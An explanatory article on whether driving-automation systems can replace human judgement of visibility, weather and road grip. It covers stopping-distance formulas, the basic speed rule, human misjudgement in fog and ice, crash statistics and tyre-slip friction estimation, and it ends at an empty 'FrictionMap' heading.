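# Can driving-automation systems replace human judgement about visibility, weather and road grip?

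## Why the posted speed limit is not a safe speed

A fixed speed limit sign shows the same number in sunshine, in fog and on black ice. Traffic law leaves the driver to work out how much slower to go in poor conditions. Driving-automation systems steer, brake and accelerate a road vehicle for sustained periods. Some work only while a human driver watches the road and stays ready to correct them. Others do all the driving themselves under stated conditions, possibly with nobody at the wheel, and so take on the task of choosing a safe speed as well.

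Engineers do not usually set speed limits with bad weather in mind. Los Angeles County Public Works' *Speed Limits* describes them as a guide to safe and orderly traffic "under normal conditions". The county's engineers start with the prevailing speed, which 85 percent of motorists do not exceed, on the view that most people drive reasonably. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Guidelines for Selecting Speed Limits* endorses the same method even where the resulting limit is higher than the road's inferred design speed (roughly, the speed its curves and sight lines would support). The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) offers a web tool that recommends a limit from inputs such as road type, traffic volume, measured speeds and terrain, but weather is not among the inputs the agency names.

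### Stopping distance

A driver needs time to notice a hazard and press the brake, and the car then needs distance to stop. A car travelling at speed v covers a distance vt during the driver's reaction time t, before it starts to slow.

The braking distance depends on grip. Grip, which engineers call the maximum friction coefficient and write as μ, is the largest horizontal force a tyre can get from the road, divided by the load on the tyre. A car of mass m on a level road presses down with a force mg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), so its tyres can supply a braking force of at most μmg. Over a braking distance b, that force does work equal to μmgb. The car stops when this work equals its kinetic energy, ½mv². Solving for b gives v²/(2μg), and the mass cancels out. The full stopping distance d is therefore

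d = vt + v²/(2μg)

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, and halving the grip doubles it.

Assuming the 1.5-second reaction time commonly used for an alert driver, a car at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) travels 42 m before the brakes act. On a dry road with a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.8, it needs another 49 m to stop, for a total of about 91 m. The total is 140 m on a wet road (μ = 0.4) and 435 m on ice (μ = 0.1).

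If a driver first sees an obstacle 91 m ahead, the car has just enough room to stop on the dry road. On the wet road it hits the obstacle at 71 km/h. On the ice it hits at 94 km/h, barely below its speed when the driver first saw the obstacle.

### The highest speed that sight allows

Drivers cannot choose how far they see, but they can choose how fast they go, so it helps to turn the formula round. Sight distance, S, is how far ahead the driver or the system can reliably detect something it would have to stop for. Setting d equal to S gives a quadratic equation in v, whose positive solution is

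v = μg(√(t² + 2S/(μg)) − t)

This is the highest speed from which the car can still stop within the distance the driver can see. The following figures assume a reaction time of 1.5 seconds.

| Surface | μ | Stopping distance from 100 km/h | Highest speed, S = 25 m | Highest speed, S = 50 m | Highest speed, S = 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 0.8 | 91 m | 41 km/h | 67 km/h | 106 km/h |
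| Wet road | 0.4 | 140 m | 34 km/h | 53 km/h | 82 km/h |
| Hard, cold ice | 0.2 | 238 m | 27 km/h | 41 km/h | 62 km/h |
| Very slippery ice | 0.1 | 435 m | 20 km/h | 31 km/h | 45 km/h |

Fog and ice each lower the safe speed, and together they lower it further. Darkness can also lower it, even in clear weather. US manuals for commercial drivers give the reach of low-beam headlights as about 250 feet (76 m). That limits the safe speed on a dry road to about 89 km/h.

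By the same formula, a machine that cut the reaction time from 1.5 seconds to 0.5 would raise the safe speed for a 50 m view from 67 to 88 km/h on the dry road, but only from 31 to 34 km/h on the slipperiest ice. Most of the stopping distance on ice is braking distance, which quicker reactions don't shorten.

### How much grip real roads offer

The values of μ in the table are round numbers, and measurements on real roads vary widely around them. Müller and Müller, in *Comparison of standardised roughness measurement methods and friction potential tests*, report 2,080 emergency stops at 32 points on roads in and around Berlin. At each point the driver braked hard enough to activate the anti-lock system, and an accelerometer recorded the deceleration. The values of μ ranged from 0.66 to 1.05 on dry asphalt, 0.67 to 0.99 on dry concrete and 0.53 to 0.85 on dry cobblestones. At 100 km/h, the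 range for dry asphalt alone corresponds to stopping distances between 79 and 101 m.

A road authority's skid-resistance map gives only a moderate indication of the grip a particular car will get on particular tyres. Müller and Müller compared their braking results with two standard instruments. One is a pendulum that drags a rubber block across the wetted surface, and its readings had almost no correlation with dry braking (r = 0.07). The other is a truck that tows an angled test wheel over a thin film of water, and its readings correlated better (r = 0.61) in a comparison on the same day.

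Friction is lower and harder to predict on winter roads. *Friction as a Measure of Slippery Road Surfaces*, by Haavasoja and Pilli-Sihvola, gives a friction coefficient (μ) of about 0.80 ± 0.10 for dry asphalt and about 0.20 for hard ice. A value of μ = 0.1 is therefore pessimistic and suits wet ice near its melting point.

Weather alone does not determine grip either. Haavasoja and Pilli-Sihvola describe two neighbouring roads at the same moment, both at about −6 °C in light snow. Grip in the wheel tracks was below 0.40 on one and above 0.60 on the other, which had received more salt. Salty water freezes into a softer ice that tyres can break through, so a frozen road may still be fairly safe. If the temperature drops a few degrees further, the same road can turn slippery with no new snow. Grip measurements are also somewhat uncertain. In *Winter Maintenance Performance Measurement Using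 Friction Testing*, a survey of winter practice for Canadian road agencies, Zein (2009) cites a finding that one device's readings can differ by about 5 percent between consecutive runs over the same surface, and warns against comparing figures from different countries' instruments.

### What the formula leaves out

The calculation assumes that a car brakes in a straight line on a level, uniform surface towards a stationary object. Other conditions mostly lengthen the stopping distance, so the speeds in the table are better read as upper limits.

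Downhill slopes increase braking distance most when grip is low. On a downhill gradient s, gravity cancels part of the braking force, and the braking distance becomes roughly v²/(2g(μ − s)). A 6 percent descent adds 4 m to the dry braking distance from 100 km/h. On ice with μ = 0.1, the same descent increases the distance from 393 m to 983 m, and on a 10 percent descent the car cannot stop.

Cornering leaves a tyre with less grip for braking. *The relationship between connected and autonomous vehicles, and skidding resistance* (Bullas, Andriejauskas and colleagues, 2020), a literature review for the English motorway agency, explains this with the friction circle, in which braking and cornering forces share the same limited total. A flat curve with a radius of 400 m requires a friction coefficient (μ) of about 0.2 at 100 km/h. If μ is only 0.1, a car will slide off that curve at any speed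 above 71 km/h, even without braking. Tall vehicles may tip over before they slide. *CMV Driving Tips*, from the US truck and bus regulator FMCSA, warns that large trucks have lost control and rolled over on curves at the posted speed.

Slip is the difference between how fast a tyre rolls and how fast the car moves, or between where the wheel points and where it travels. Bullas and colleagues note that grip typically peaks when the wheel turns 15 to 25 percent slower than it would if it were rolling freely, then falls as the wheel approaches a complete lock. A locked wheel also gives the driver almost no steering, even on a straight road. Anti-lock brakes hold the wheel near the peak, and the formula assumes that they succeed.

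On a wet road, grip changes with the car's speed, so no single μ describes the road. Below some speed, a tyre squeezes the water out through its tread. Above it, the tyre rides up on the film of water (aquaplaning), and grip for both braking and steering falls towards zero. This threshold depends on the depth of the water and the tread, so a worn tyre can lose contact in a puddle that a new one would cross safely at the same speed.

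Some hazards also move towards the car. If two drivers meet head-on in one lane, each has only half the visible distance to stop. With 50 m of visibility, the 25 m column applies, and the safe speed on a dry road drops from 67 to 41 km/h.

### The legal duty to slow down

Traffic codes express the same constraint as the basic speed rule, the legal duty to drive no faster than conditions allow, whatever the posted limit. Section 22350 of California's Vehicle Code, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, forbids any speed "greater than is reasonable or prudent having due regard for weather, visibility", traffic, and the surface and width of the road. It never allows a speed that "endangers the safety of persons or property". The City of Palm Springs states in a leaflet on how it sets limits that all 50 US states base their speed regulations on this rule.

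Under the next section of the code, available from Justia, a speed within the posted limit is lawful unless someone clearly proves that it broke the basic speed law. That proof can include evidence of fog or ice.

An older doctrine is stricter and closer to the formula. The common law required motorists to be able to stop within the range of their vision, which American lawyers widely called the "assured clear distance ahead" by the late 1920s. Ohio Revised Code *Section 4511.21* uses the same phrase, forbidding anyone to drive a vehicle faster than will let them "bring it to a stop within the assured clear distance ahead". In the notation above, d must not exceed S. Prosecutors who charge a driver under this clause need not state how fast the driver was going, because the offence depends on speed relative to sight distance. Local authorities can raise the limits on some roads but cannot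 change this rule.

Ohio's courts have firmly applied the rule that drivers must be able to stop within the distance at which they can see a discernible object in their path. In *Smiley v. Arrow Spring*, the state's Supreme Court recalled two rulings from the 1930s that applied this test to drivers who ran into vehicles ahead of them at night. Breaking the rule counted as negligence in itself. In *State v. Klein* (1998), the Ohio Court of Appeals held that snow or ice on the road is no legal excuse, so a driver must be able to stop in the prevailing conditions.

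Section 3 of Germany's road traffic code, in the text published by juris, requires drivers to keep constant control of the vehicle and to adapt their speed to the road, traffic, visibility and weather, as well as to their own abilities, the vehicle and its load. When fog, snowfall or rain cuts visibility below 50 m, the maximum speed is 50 km/h, or lower if the situation requires it. Drivers must always be able to stop within the distance they can see.

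The formula shows why that last clause is needed. From 50 km/h, a car stops in about 33 m on a dry road and 45 m on a wet one, so a driver at the cap can stop within the visible distance when visibility is just under 50 m. On ice with μ = 0.1, the car needs 119 m. If fog cuts visibility to 30 m, 50 km/h is too fast even on dry asphalt.

Authorities can also adjust the posted limit to suit conditions. California may post 40, 35, 30 or 25 mph for prevailing snow or ice (Public.Law, *Vehicle Code section 22363*). Ohio's transport director may vary limits with the weather on certain interstates. The U.S. Department of Transportation lists guidance on variable limits for places where wet-weather stopping distance exceeds the available sight distance. Such signs help where authorities install them and keep them up to date.

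FMCSA's rule of thumb for truck drivers is to cut speed by a third on wet roads and by half or more on packed snow, so 60 mph becomes 40 mph and then 30 mph or less. The stopping-distance formula is slightly more lenient for a passenger car, which would have to slow to about 46 mph with a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.4, and about 35 mph with 0.2, the figure for hard ice, to keep its dry stopping distance from 60 mph. The stricter advice suits trucks because FMCSA estimates that a loaded trailer's braking distance is 20 to 40 percent longer than a passenger vehicle's. Drivers do not always slow down enough, and the agency cites a study in which 23 percent of large-truck crashes happened while truck or bus drivers were going too fast for conditions.

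### Levels of automation and the operational design domain

Who carries this duty in an automated car depends on what the system does. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the source of the standard vocabulary, sorts systems into levels from 0 (no automation) to 5. A Level 1 system controls either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system controls both. Both levels are driver assistance, so a human must watch at all times and remains responsible. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the complete driving task while it is engaged, and SAE calls it an automated driving system. A Level 3 system may still issue a transition demand, a request that the human take over. A Level 4 system must reach a safe stop without human help, and a Level 5 system could drive wherever and whenever a human driver reasonably could. Features that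 only warn the driver or intervene briefly, such as emergency braking, fall outside the scale.

Every driving-automation system below Level 5 has an operational design domain, the set of conditions (roads, speeds, weather, light) in which its maker designed it to operate. A domain might cover motorways by day in no more than light rain. The maker sets these limits in advance, so excluding dense fog protects people only if the system or a human supervisor can tell during the drive when fog has become dense. United Nations regulations address parts of this problem through vehicle requirements.

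### What judging conditions consists of

Müller and Müller observe that drivers mostly assess grip for themselves today, and that highly automated vehicles will have to obtain the information independently. Grip is only one of the things a driver assesses. The formulas and the legal rules together call for five separate judgements:

1. Estimating grip on the stretch of road where the car would have to brake, which lies ahead of the wheels.
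2. Estimating sight distance for the objects that matter, such as an unlit car or a person in dark clothes.
3. Recognising when either estimate has become unreliable.
4. Choosing a speed from the two estimates, with a margin for error.
5. Deciding not to drive, or to stop driving.

Visibility is a property of the air, measured as the greatest distance at which a dark object can be distinguished from the background. Sight distance is how far a particular observer can see, so it can be short even on a clear day if a driver's windscreen is filthy or a camera has mud on its lens.

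A sensor that detects nothing ahead gives the same output whether the road is empty or the sensor is blind. Degradation detection is meant to tell these cases apart by recognising when a system's sensors no longer see well enough. Errors about grip are equally hard to notice from inside the car, because gentle braking feels the same on a road with μ = 0.4 as on one with μ = 0.1. Suppose a system that can see 50 m ahead mistakes an icy road for a wet one and drives at 53 km/h, which would be correct on a wet road. If an obstacle appears at the edge of its view, the system brakes at once and as hard as the tyres allow, but still hits the obstacle at 46 km/h.

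The decision not to drive also has a legal basis. In wintry conditions, German drivers whose vehicles are exempt from winter-tyre rules must check before setting out whether the trip is necessary, according to Haufe's *Allgemeine Verkehrsregeln*. Under eCFR's *Hazardous conditions; extreme caution*, US truck and bus drivers must slow down when snow, ice, fog or smoke affects visibility or traction, and must stop operating the vehicle if conditions become dangerous enough. If stopping at once would put passengers in greater danger, as it might on a motorway in fog, the driver may continue to the nearest point where they are safe.

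## How well human drivers judge fog and ice

Driving-automation systems take over judging visibility and grip from people, who often misjudge both. Psychologists have measured how fog distorts drivers' sense of speed, and Finnish researchers have asked drivers on winter roads how slippery the surface was. These results, together with crash records, give a rough idea of what a machine would have to match.

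### Speed in fog

For years the usual explanation for fast driving in fog was an illusion. Snowden, Stimpson and Ruddle (1998), in *Speed perception fogs up as visibility drops*, used simulated fog and concluded that drivers in fog think they are going far more slowly than they are, and so speed up. Earlier laboratory work supported this, finding that patterns moving across a screen seem slower when their contrast (the difference in brightness from the background) is low.

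Pretto, Bresciani and colleagues (2012), in *Foggy perception slows us down*, objected that such experiments had reduced contrast evenly across the whole picture. In real fog, contrast falls with distance because there are more droplets between the eye and the object. The contrast of an object at distance d is proportional to e^(−fd), where f is the density of the fog, so the road just in front of the car stays fairly clear while the road further off disappears. An even loss of contrast is closer to looking through a dirty or misted windscreen.

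Pretto and colleagues seated twelve experienced drivers in a mock-up car, facing a curved screen that filled almost their whole field of view. The drivers watched pairs of road scenes, each lasting 0.7 seconds, and judged which moved faster. One scene showed clear air at 40, 60 or 90 km/h. The other was clear, foggy or covered by an even veil, and a computer adjusted its speed between trials to find the speed at which the two seemed equally fast. In a separate experiment, ten other drivers practised the same three speeds in clear air and then tried to hold them without a speedometer. The fog and the veil removed the same amount of contrast overall and differed only in where they removed it. The table gives averages over the three speeds.

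| View | Speed that seemed equal to the clear scene's | Speed drivers held when aiming for the target |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 65 km/h | 85 km/h |
| Fog, visibility 30 m | 55 km/h | 77 km/h |
| Fog, visibility 10 m | 42 km/h | 71 km/h |
| Even veil, moderate | 96 km/h | 94 km/h |
| Even veil, severe | 95 km/h | 101 km/h |

Fog made speed seem higher, and drivers slowed down. In the thicker fog, a scene moving at 42 km/h looked as fast as a clear one at 65 km/h. Drivers sped up with the veil, which made speed seem lower, as Snowden and colleagues had found.

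To test whether this was due to where contrast was lost, Pretto and colleagues created an artificial "anti-fog" that hides the nearby road and leaves the distance clear. Ten more drivers, aiming for 60 km/h, averaged 68 km/h in clear air, 53 km/h in fog and 104 km/h in anti-fog. A driver looking ahead sees the distant road in the centre of the visual field and the nearby road moving past at the edges. Speed seems higher when the edges are clearer than the centre, as in fog, and lower when the centre is clearer, as in anti-fog.

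The older finding still applies to a misted windscreen, the human driver's equivalent of a dirty sensor. Drivers in Pretto and colleagues' study were also worse at telling two speeds apart through the veil than in clear air or fog. Sudkamp and Souto (2023) describe the effect of a general loss of contrast in the same way, and add that people drive too fast when they accelerate to a set speed without a speedometer. Drivers who check the speedometer can correct the error.

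Fog's effect on perceived speed makes drivers slow down, but not nearly enough. By the stopping-distance formula, a driver with 30 m of visibility should not exceed 46 km/h on a dry road, but the drivers in the simulator averaged 77 km/h. With 10 m of visibility the limit is 20 km/h, and they averaged 71 km/h. They were trying to reproduce a set speed on an empty road, so the experiment measured their perception of speed, not how fast they would have chosen to drive. On US freeways, low visibility lowers average speeds by 10 to 12 percent, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *How Do Weather Events Affect Roads?*. A driver who slows from 100 km/h to 88 km/h still needs about 75 m to stop on a dry road.

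Many drivers also follow too closely in fog. *The foggy effect of egocentric distance in a nonverbal paradigm* (2021) treats fog's effect on perceived speed as well established, and lists short gaps between cars and excessive speed as two dangerous habits that are more common in fog. The usual explanation for the short gaps is that fog makes the car in front look further away than it is. If a driver is following 25 m behind another car at 80 km/h, and the front car hits a stationary vehicle and stops almost instantly, a driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds will travel 33 m before braking and hit the wreck at full speed. The next driver may do the same. Culham (2012), in *New ideas on how drivers perceive speed emerge from the fog*, describes an 87-vehicle pile-up on Canada's Highway 401 in 1999, after thick fog formed.

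### Grip on winter roads

*Effects of weather-controlled variable message signing on driver behaviour* (Rämä, 2001) identifies failing to recognise slipperiness and adapting too little to it as the main human errors behind winter crashes in Finland. In a 1994 study by Heinijoki, only 14 percent of Finnish drivers on slippery roads judged the road slippery, and more than half thought its grip was normal. *Kelitiedotuksen kokeminen ja vaikutukset* (Kilpeläinen and Summala, 2002), a study for the Finnish Road Administration, also cites Heinijoki's finding that 25.5 percent of the drivers rated the road two or three classes grippier on a four-class scale than measurements showed.

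Sihvola (2009), in *Driver assessment of road weather conditions and road weather information*, made a similar comparison with 308 drivers in the winter of 2007–2008. Interviewers questioned them at service stations and by the roadside, near automatic stations that monitor weather and road conditions, aiming for days with poor or hazardous conditions. According to the stations, the road was slippery or quite slippery during 36 percent of the interviews. About half of the drivers called it slippery or very slippery, but their opinions did not depend on what the nearby station had recorded. When the road was slippery, one driver in three thought it almost non-slippery, and some thought it not slippery at all.

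A weather station monitors only a small patch of road. Sihvola points out that a driver who reports ice when the station detects none may have crossed a slippery spot elsewhere. The same limitation may explain why some drivers missed ice that the station detected. Inexperience is an unlikely explanation, because few of the drivers were young or drove less than 10,000 km a year, and about a fifth were driving heavy vehicles.

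Kilpeläinen and Summala found somewhat better judgement among 1,460 drivers who filled in questionnaires at service stations in the winter of 2001–2002. They used weather-station records to sort the conditions into ten types of slipperiness. Drivers' ratings differed between the types, and were relatively high when snow was falling on an icy road or together with hoarfrost. On one November day, heavy snow made conditions on Highway 6 very poor until about 11:40, when the snowfall eased and road crews began treating the surface. From about noon, drivers rated the road as better and measured speeds rose. Drivers seem to judge grip largely by the snow they can see.

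Ice without snow gives drivers few such cues. Rämä explains that a driver who goes too fast on it usually gets no warning before losing grip. People are also slow to abandon a first impression, so a driver who set out on a bare road needs strong evidence to decide that the surface has changed. On a short stretch of ice on a bridge, that evidence comes too late.

Drivers who notice ice must also slow down enough to stop safely. Rämä reports that average speeds are roughly 4 km/h lower on slippery roads than in good winter conditions, and Sihvola reports the same difference in police radar data between times with poor and normal road-weather forecasts. On hard ice with μ = 0.2, slowing from 80 to 76 km/h shortens the stopping distance from 159 m to 145 m. The driver would have to slow to 48 km/h to stop within 65 m, the distance a car needs from 80 km/h on a dry road.

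Drivers also do not respond more strongly as the danger grows. Kilpeläinen and Summala cite Finnish measurements in which cars went as fast on very slippery roads as on fairly slippery ones, or even faster, and critically short gaps between cars were almost as common. *Relationships between road slipperiness, traffic accident risk and winter road maintenance activity* (Norrman, Eriksson and Lindqvist, 2000) cites Swedish studies in which drivers adjusted their speed poorly even when the hazard was clearly visible, so some of this must be a failure to respond rather than to notice the danger.

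Giving drivers information about the conditions helps a little. Rämä studied a Finnish road where electronic signs changed the speed limit with the weather. Lowering the limit from 100 to 80 km/h cut the average speed in winter by 3.4 km/h, and the signs worked best when the bad conditions were hard to see. In Sihvola's study, drivers who had received road-weather information drove 5 km/h slower than others when poor conditions were forecast. Sihvola acknowledges that worried drivers may be more likely to check the forecast, so the information may explain only part of the difference.

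### What crash statistics show

From 2019 to 2023, about 12 percent of US crashes happened in bad weather, or nearly 745,000 of some 6 million a year on average, according to the Federal Highway Administration. These crashes killed about 3,800 people a year, 9 percent of all road deaths. Some 77 percent of the crashes happened in rain or mist, 18 percent in snow, sleet or other freezing precipitation, and 4 percent in fog, smoke, dust or blowing snow. About 15 people died per 1,000 crashes in low visibility, compared with 5 per 1,000 in rain.

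These figures count crashes by the weather at the time, so they leave out a crash on black ice under a clear sky. The agency gives no current share for crashes on wet, snowy or icy surfaces. The often-quoted US figure of 21 percent is old, as is the 22 percent ten-year average in the Federal Highway Administration's *Collaboration Across the Road Weather Enterprise*. Earlier official counts also included crashes on wet, snowy or icy pavement, so the drop to 12 percent does not mean that driving in bad weather has become safer.

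Nor does a share of crashes give the risk per kilometre, which also depends on how much people drive in bad weather. If c is the share of crashes that happen in bad weather and e is the share of kilometres that people drive in it, the risk per kilometre relative to good weather is

c(1 − e) / (e(1 − c))

If 12 percent of crashes happen in bad weather, bad weather adds no risk if 12 percent of kilometres are also driven in it. If the share of kilometres is 6 percent, bad weather roughly doubles the risk, and if it is 3 percent, bad weather multiplies the risk by 4.4. Few countries measure this share well. Rämä cites Finnish estimates that the risk of an injury crash is over nine times higher on snowy roads and 20 times higher on icy roads than on dry, bare ones. A Norwegian estimate for snow and ice together is only 2.5 times. Rämä calls such figures approximate because there is little data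 on how much people drive in each condition.

Norrman and colleagues calculated hourly crash rates by matching 246 police-reported crashes from three winters in Halland, a county in southern Sweden, with records from roadside weather stations. When rain or sleet fell on a frozen road, crashes were 11.6 times as frequent as the average for the month. The rate was 6.1 times the average when snow fell on a frozen road, and 0.7 times the average on roads that were not slippery. The highest figure is rough because it is based on about eleven crashes. Hourly rates also don't account for traffic volume, so if fewer people drive in freezing rain, the risk to each of them increases even more than the hourly rate does.

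### What people do well and badly

Drivers use many clues besides the look of the road. *Friction measurement methods and correlation between road friction and traffic safety*, a Swedish review, lists the weather, the sound of the tyres and the car's sliding movements among the things they respond to. An experienced driver also notices when the steering goes light. Spray from the car in front shows that the water on the road is still liquid. If the spray stops while the road still looks wet, the water may have frozen. Brake lights and cars in the ditch warn of trouble ahead. Some drivers brake gently on an empty stretch to test the grip.

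Local experience matters too. Norrman and colleagues cite a finding that crash rates in hazardous conditions are higher in southern Sweden, where slippery roads are rarer, than in the north. They also note that crashes increase when snow first starts to fall and level off as drivers get used to it.

People can also decide not to go. Kilpeläinen and Summala could not interview drivers who had stayed at home, but they found that on working days with a forecast of very poor conditions, 17 percent of drivers were on leisure trips, compared with 33 percent otherwise. Sihvola found about 10 percent less traffic in poor or hazardous conditions. Drivers on work trips seldom said they could have cancelled or postponed the trip. Kilpeläinen and Summala also found that drivers in a hurry reported a target speed 2.5 km/h higher in an 80 km/h zone, shorter following distances and more overtaking.

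Drivers judge danger worst when they cannot see it or get no warning. Black ice looks like wet asphalt or bare road. Floodwater hides the road beneath it, so a driver cannot tell a shallow puddle from a dip or a washed-out surface, and another car's safe crossing proves little if that car was taller or took a different line. In fog, drivers use the tail lights ahead as a guide, which encourages them to follow too closely and leads to pile-ups. Warning systems can make a large difference. According to the Federal Highway Administration, a stretch of Interstate 75 in Tennessee had more than 200 fog-related crashes between 1973 and 1993, and just one between 1994 and 2002, after the state installed a fog detection and warning system. Fog crashes come in clusters, so a before-and-after count can easily exaggerate or understate the effect, but few road-safety measures show a drop this large.

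### Three standards of comparison

"As good as a human driver" can mean three things. The first standard is the average of all drivers on the road, including those who are tired, hurried or unaware of the ice. The second is a "careful and competent" driver, wording similar to that in United Nations rules for automated vehicles, who obeys the basic speed rule and allows for what they cannot see. The third is the best performance a driver or machine could achieve with quick reactions and full knowledge of the conditions, within the limits of grip and sight distance.

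Suppose a road has an 80 km/h limit and is coated in hard ice (μ = 0.2), and the driver can see 65 m ahead, just far enough to stop from 80 km/h on a dry road. In the table, the average driver is assumed to slow by 4 km/h, as in the Finnish studies, and the best attainable driver is assumed to react in 0.5 seconds instead of 1.5.

| Standard | Speed | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 76 km/h | 145 m |
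| Careful and competent driver | 48 km/h | 65 m |
| Best attainable | 54 km/h | 65 m |

If a stopped car comes into view at 65 m, the average driver hits it at 64 km/h, while the other two stop in time. Quick reactions let a driver go only 6 km/h faster than the careful driver, so most of the possible improvement comes from knowing that the ice is there. *Difficult driving conditions*, from Finland's road-safety organisation Liikenneturva, tells drivers to greatly increase their following distance on slippery roads. A careful driver who cannot tell whether a road near freezing point is wet or icy has to assume ice and drive slowly for many kilometres that turn out to be only wet. A machine that could reliably detect ice would need to slow down only where there was ice.

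Comparing crash rates measures a machine against the average driver, because the human rate reflects how everyone on the road actually drove. The comparison is fair only if it uses crashes per kilometre on similar roads in similar weather. A machine that drove at 65 km/h on the icy road above would probably crash less often than people do, but it would still be going too fast to stop within the distance it could see.

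## Estimating grip from the car's own wheels

A car can estimate grip from how its tyres respond to the road, much as a driver does by braking gently. Modern cars already measure the speed of each wheel, the steering angle, and their own acceleration and rate of turn. Engineers call methods that use these signals effect-based because they infer grip from the car's response. Cause-based methods instead use cameras, thermometers and other instruments to detect what makes a road slippery, such as water or ice.

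### Force and slip

A tyre slips a little whenever it transmits a force, because the tread deforms where it touches the road. As slip increases from zero, the horizontal force on the tyre divided by the load on it, f, first rises almost in a straight line. The line then bends as part of the contact patch starts to slide, and f peaks at a value called the grip, μ. Beyond the peak, f falls, so a wheel that passes the peak under steady braking soon locks.

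Ordinary driving uses only the start of this curve. In normal driving, f stays below 0.2 and the slip is a few parts per thousand (Gustafsson, 1996, *Slip-Based Tire-Road Friction Estimation*). Fichtinger, Edelmann and colleagues (2023), in *Slip slope change detection based on active drive force excitation*, simulate a 2,600 kg electric car that needs about 290 N, roughly 1 percent of its weight, to overcome air resistance at 100 km/h.

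The brush model, which treats the tread as a row of elastic bristles, shows how little this part of the curve reveals about the peak. If σ is the slip and C is the slope of the curve at its start, then

f = μ[1 − (1 − Cσ/(3μ))³]

until σ reaches 3μ/C, after which f stays at μ. (The model leaves out the fall after the peak, and reaches the peak earlier than most real tyres do.) The table gives f for C = 40, a value in the range that Gustafsson measured.

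| Slip | Dry road, μ = 0.8 | Wet road, μ = 0.4 | Very slippery ice, μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.096 | 0.092 | 0.070 |
| 1% | 0.337 | 0.281 | 0.100 |
| 3% | 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.100 |

The first row corresponds to gentle acceleration of about 1 m/s². The dry and wet roads have very different grip, yet f differs between them by only 0.004. In *Design of Tyre Force Excitation for Tyre-Road Friction Estimation*, Albinsson, Bruzelius and colleagues (2016) imitated the noise in a real car's signals using a standard deviation of 0.03 for f, over seven times that difference. Averaging many readings would reduce random noise but would not remove uncertainty about C. The two values of f differ by about 4 percent, while Gustafsson found that the measured slope varies by about 10 percent when the same test is repeated on another occasion.

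Albinsson and colleagues examined how far up the curve a car must go to predict the curve's peak. They fitted several tyre models to the lower part of curves measured for three tyres on wet asphalt and gravel, then compared the predicted peak with the real one. With noise-free data, the best model predicted μ to within 0.1 on average after the tyre had used 29 percent of the available grip. With realistic noise, the models needed between 60 and 75 percent. Prokeš, Albinsson and Laine (2016) found in *Quantification of Excitation Required for Accurate Friction Estimation* that the brush model needed 54 percent for the best combination of tyre and road and 94 percent for the worst.

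On a dry road with μ = 0.8, a car that uses 60 percent of its grip brakes at 4.7 m/s², which most drivers do only in an emergency. On ice with μ = 0.1, it brakes at 0.6 m/s². Very slippery roads are therefore the easiest to recognise, provided that the car brakes, accelerates or turns on them at all. A manoeuvre that uses much less than the available grip gives only a lower limit for μ. For example, a car that slows at 2 m/s² without sliding shows that μ is at least 0.2, which rules out the slipperiest ice but does not show whether the road is wet or dry.

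### Inferring the peak from the slope

A car would not need such large forces if the initial slope of the curve were itself a guide to grip. Gustafsson, at Linköping University in Sweden, tested this idea, known as the slip-slope method, in a front-wheel-drive Volvo. The engine torque gave the force on the front wheels. The rear wheels rolled freely, so comparing front and rear wheel speeds gave the slip. The relationship between them is

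s = f/k + δ

where s is the measured slip, k is the slope, and δ is an offset that arises because no two tyres have exactly the same radius. The offset matters because the slip is so small. A pressure change of more than 0.2 bar in any tyre shifts δ by one part per thousand, enough to distort the result.

Gustafsson used a Kalman filter to estimate k and δ together. This algorithm predicts the next measurement, compares it with the actual one, and corrects its estimates according to how uncertain they are. The filter took about a minute to follow a change in k, which kept the estimates steady but was too slow for a sudden patch of ice. A second algorithm therefore added up the recent prediction errors. If the wheels kept slipping more than predicted, it raised an alarm and made the filter adapt within a second. On a French test track, the alarm came 0.6 seconds after the car went from asphalt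 to gravel.

The system covered more than 15,000 km in the test car. On one winter tyre, the slopes were above 30 on asphalt and below 30 on snow and ice. The prototype once raised an alarm on a major highway where invisible ice was causing traffic problems, and its friction estimate was correct.

But the dividing line depended on the tyre. It was about 45 for another model, and a studded winter tyre had a slope of only about 15. Worn tyres had steeper slopes. Gustafsson proposed that the system learn the normal slope for asphalt and treat a slope 10 to 30 percent below it as a sign of a slippery road. Losing 0.5 bar of pressure in a driven tyre also lowers the slope by 20 percent, so the system could mistake a soft tyre for a slippery road. The proposed classifier therefore switched off when it detected abnormal pressure. It also stayed off for the first 10 km, while the tyres warmed up.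 The method did not work during braking or in sharp bends.

A more basic objection comes from *New results on the relation between tyre-road longitudinal stiffness* (Andrieux, Vandanjon and colleagues, 2010), which reports braking tests of a car with different tyres on several hard surfaces. The maximum grip varied almost threefold between surfaces, but the slope could not be used to distinguish them. It depended on the tyre, and was higher for summer tyres than for winter ones. A plausible explanation is that on a hard road, wet or dry, the initial slope reflects the stiffness of the rubber, while snow and gravel put a softer layer under the tread, which yields and lowers the slope.

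Gustafsson's data fit this explanation. One drive on wet asphalt gave a slope of 80, far above the threshold between asphalt and snow for that tyre, and he considered the measurement reliable. The slope can therefore reveal a change from asphalt to snow, but it is a poor measure of how much rain has reduced grip. Fichtinger and colleagues similarly treat a sudden drop in the slope as a sign of lower grip, without trying to convert it into a value of μ.

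### Kalman filters with a tyre model

Most later methods combine a Kalman filter with a model of the whole force–slip curve, rather than relying on the slope alone, and search for the value of μ that best fits the car's motion. Because the equations of that motion are not linear, many use an extended Kalman filter, which replaces the equations with straight-line approximations at each step.

A joint filter estimates μ at the same time as the car's speed, rate of turn and tyre forces. A cascaded design uses one filter to estimate the motion and forces, and a second to find the μ that would make the tyre model produce those results. In both designs, an error in the tyre model causes an error in μ. Simple tyre models have few parameters to calibrate, which matters because a production car may be running on any make of tyre, but they fit real tyre curves less closely.

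The estimates drift when the car is cruising. At very low slip, almost any μ fits the measurements about equally well, so noise and small model errors can push the estimate up or down. A common remedy is to update μ only when the slip is too large to be noise. The filter then holds its last good value until the next hard manoeuvre, which may be many kilometres later, and the road may have changed from asphalt to ice in the meantime.

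### FrictionMap

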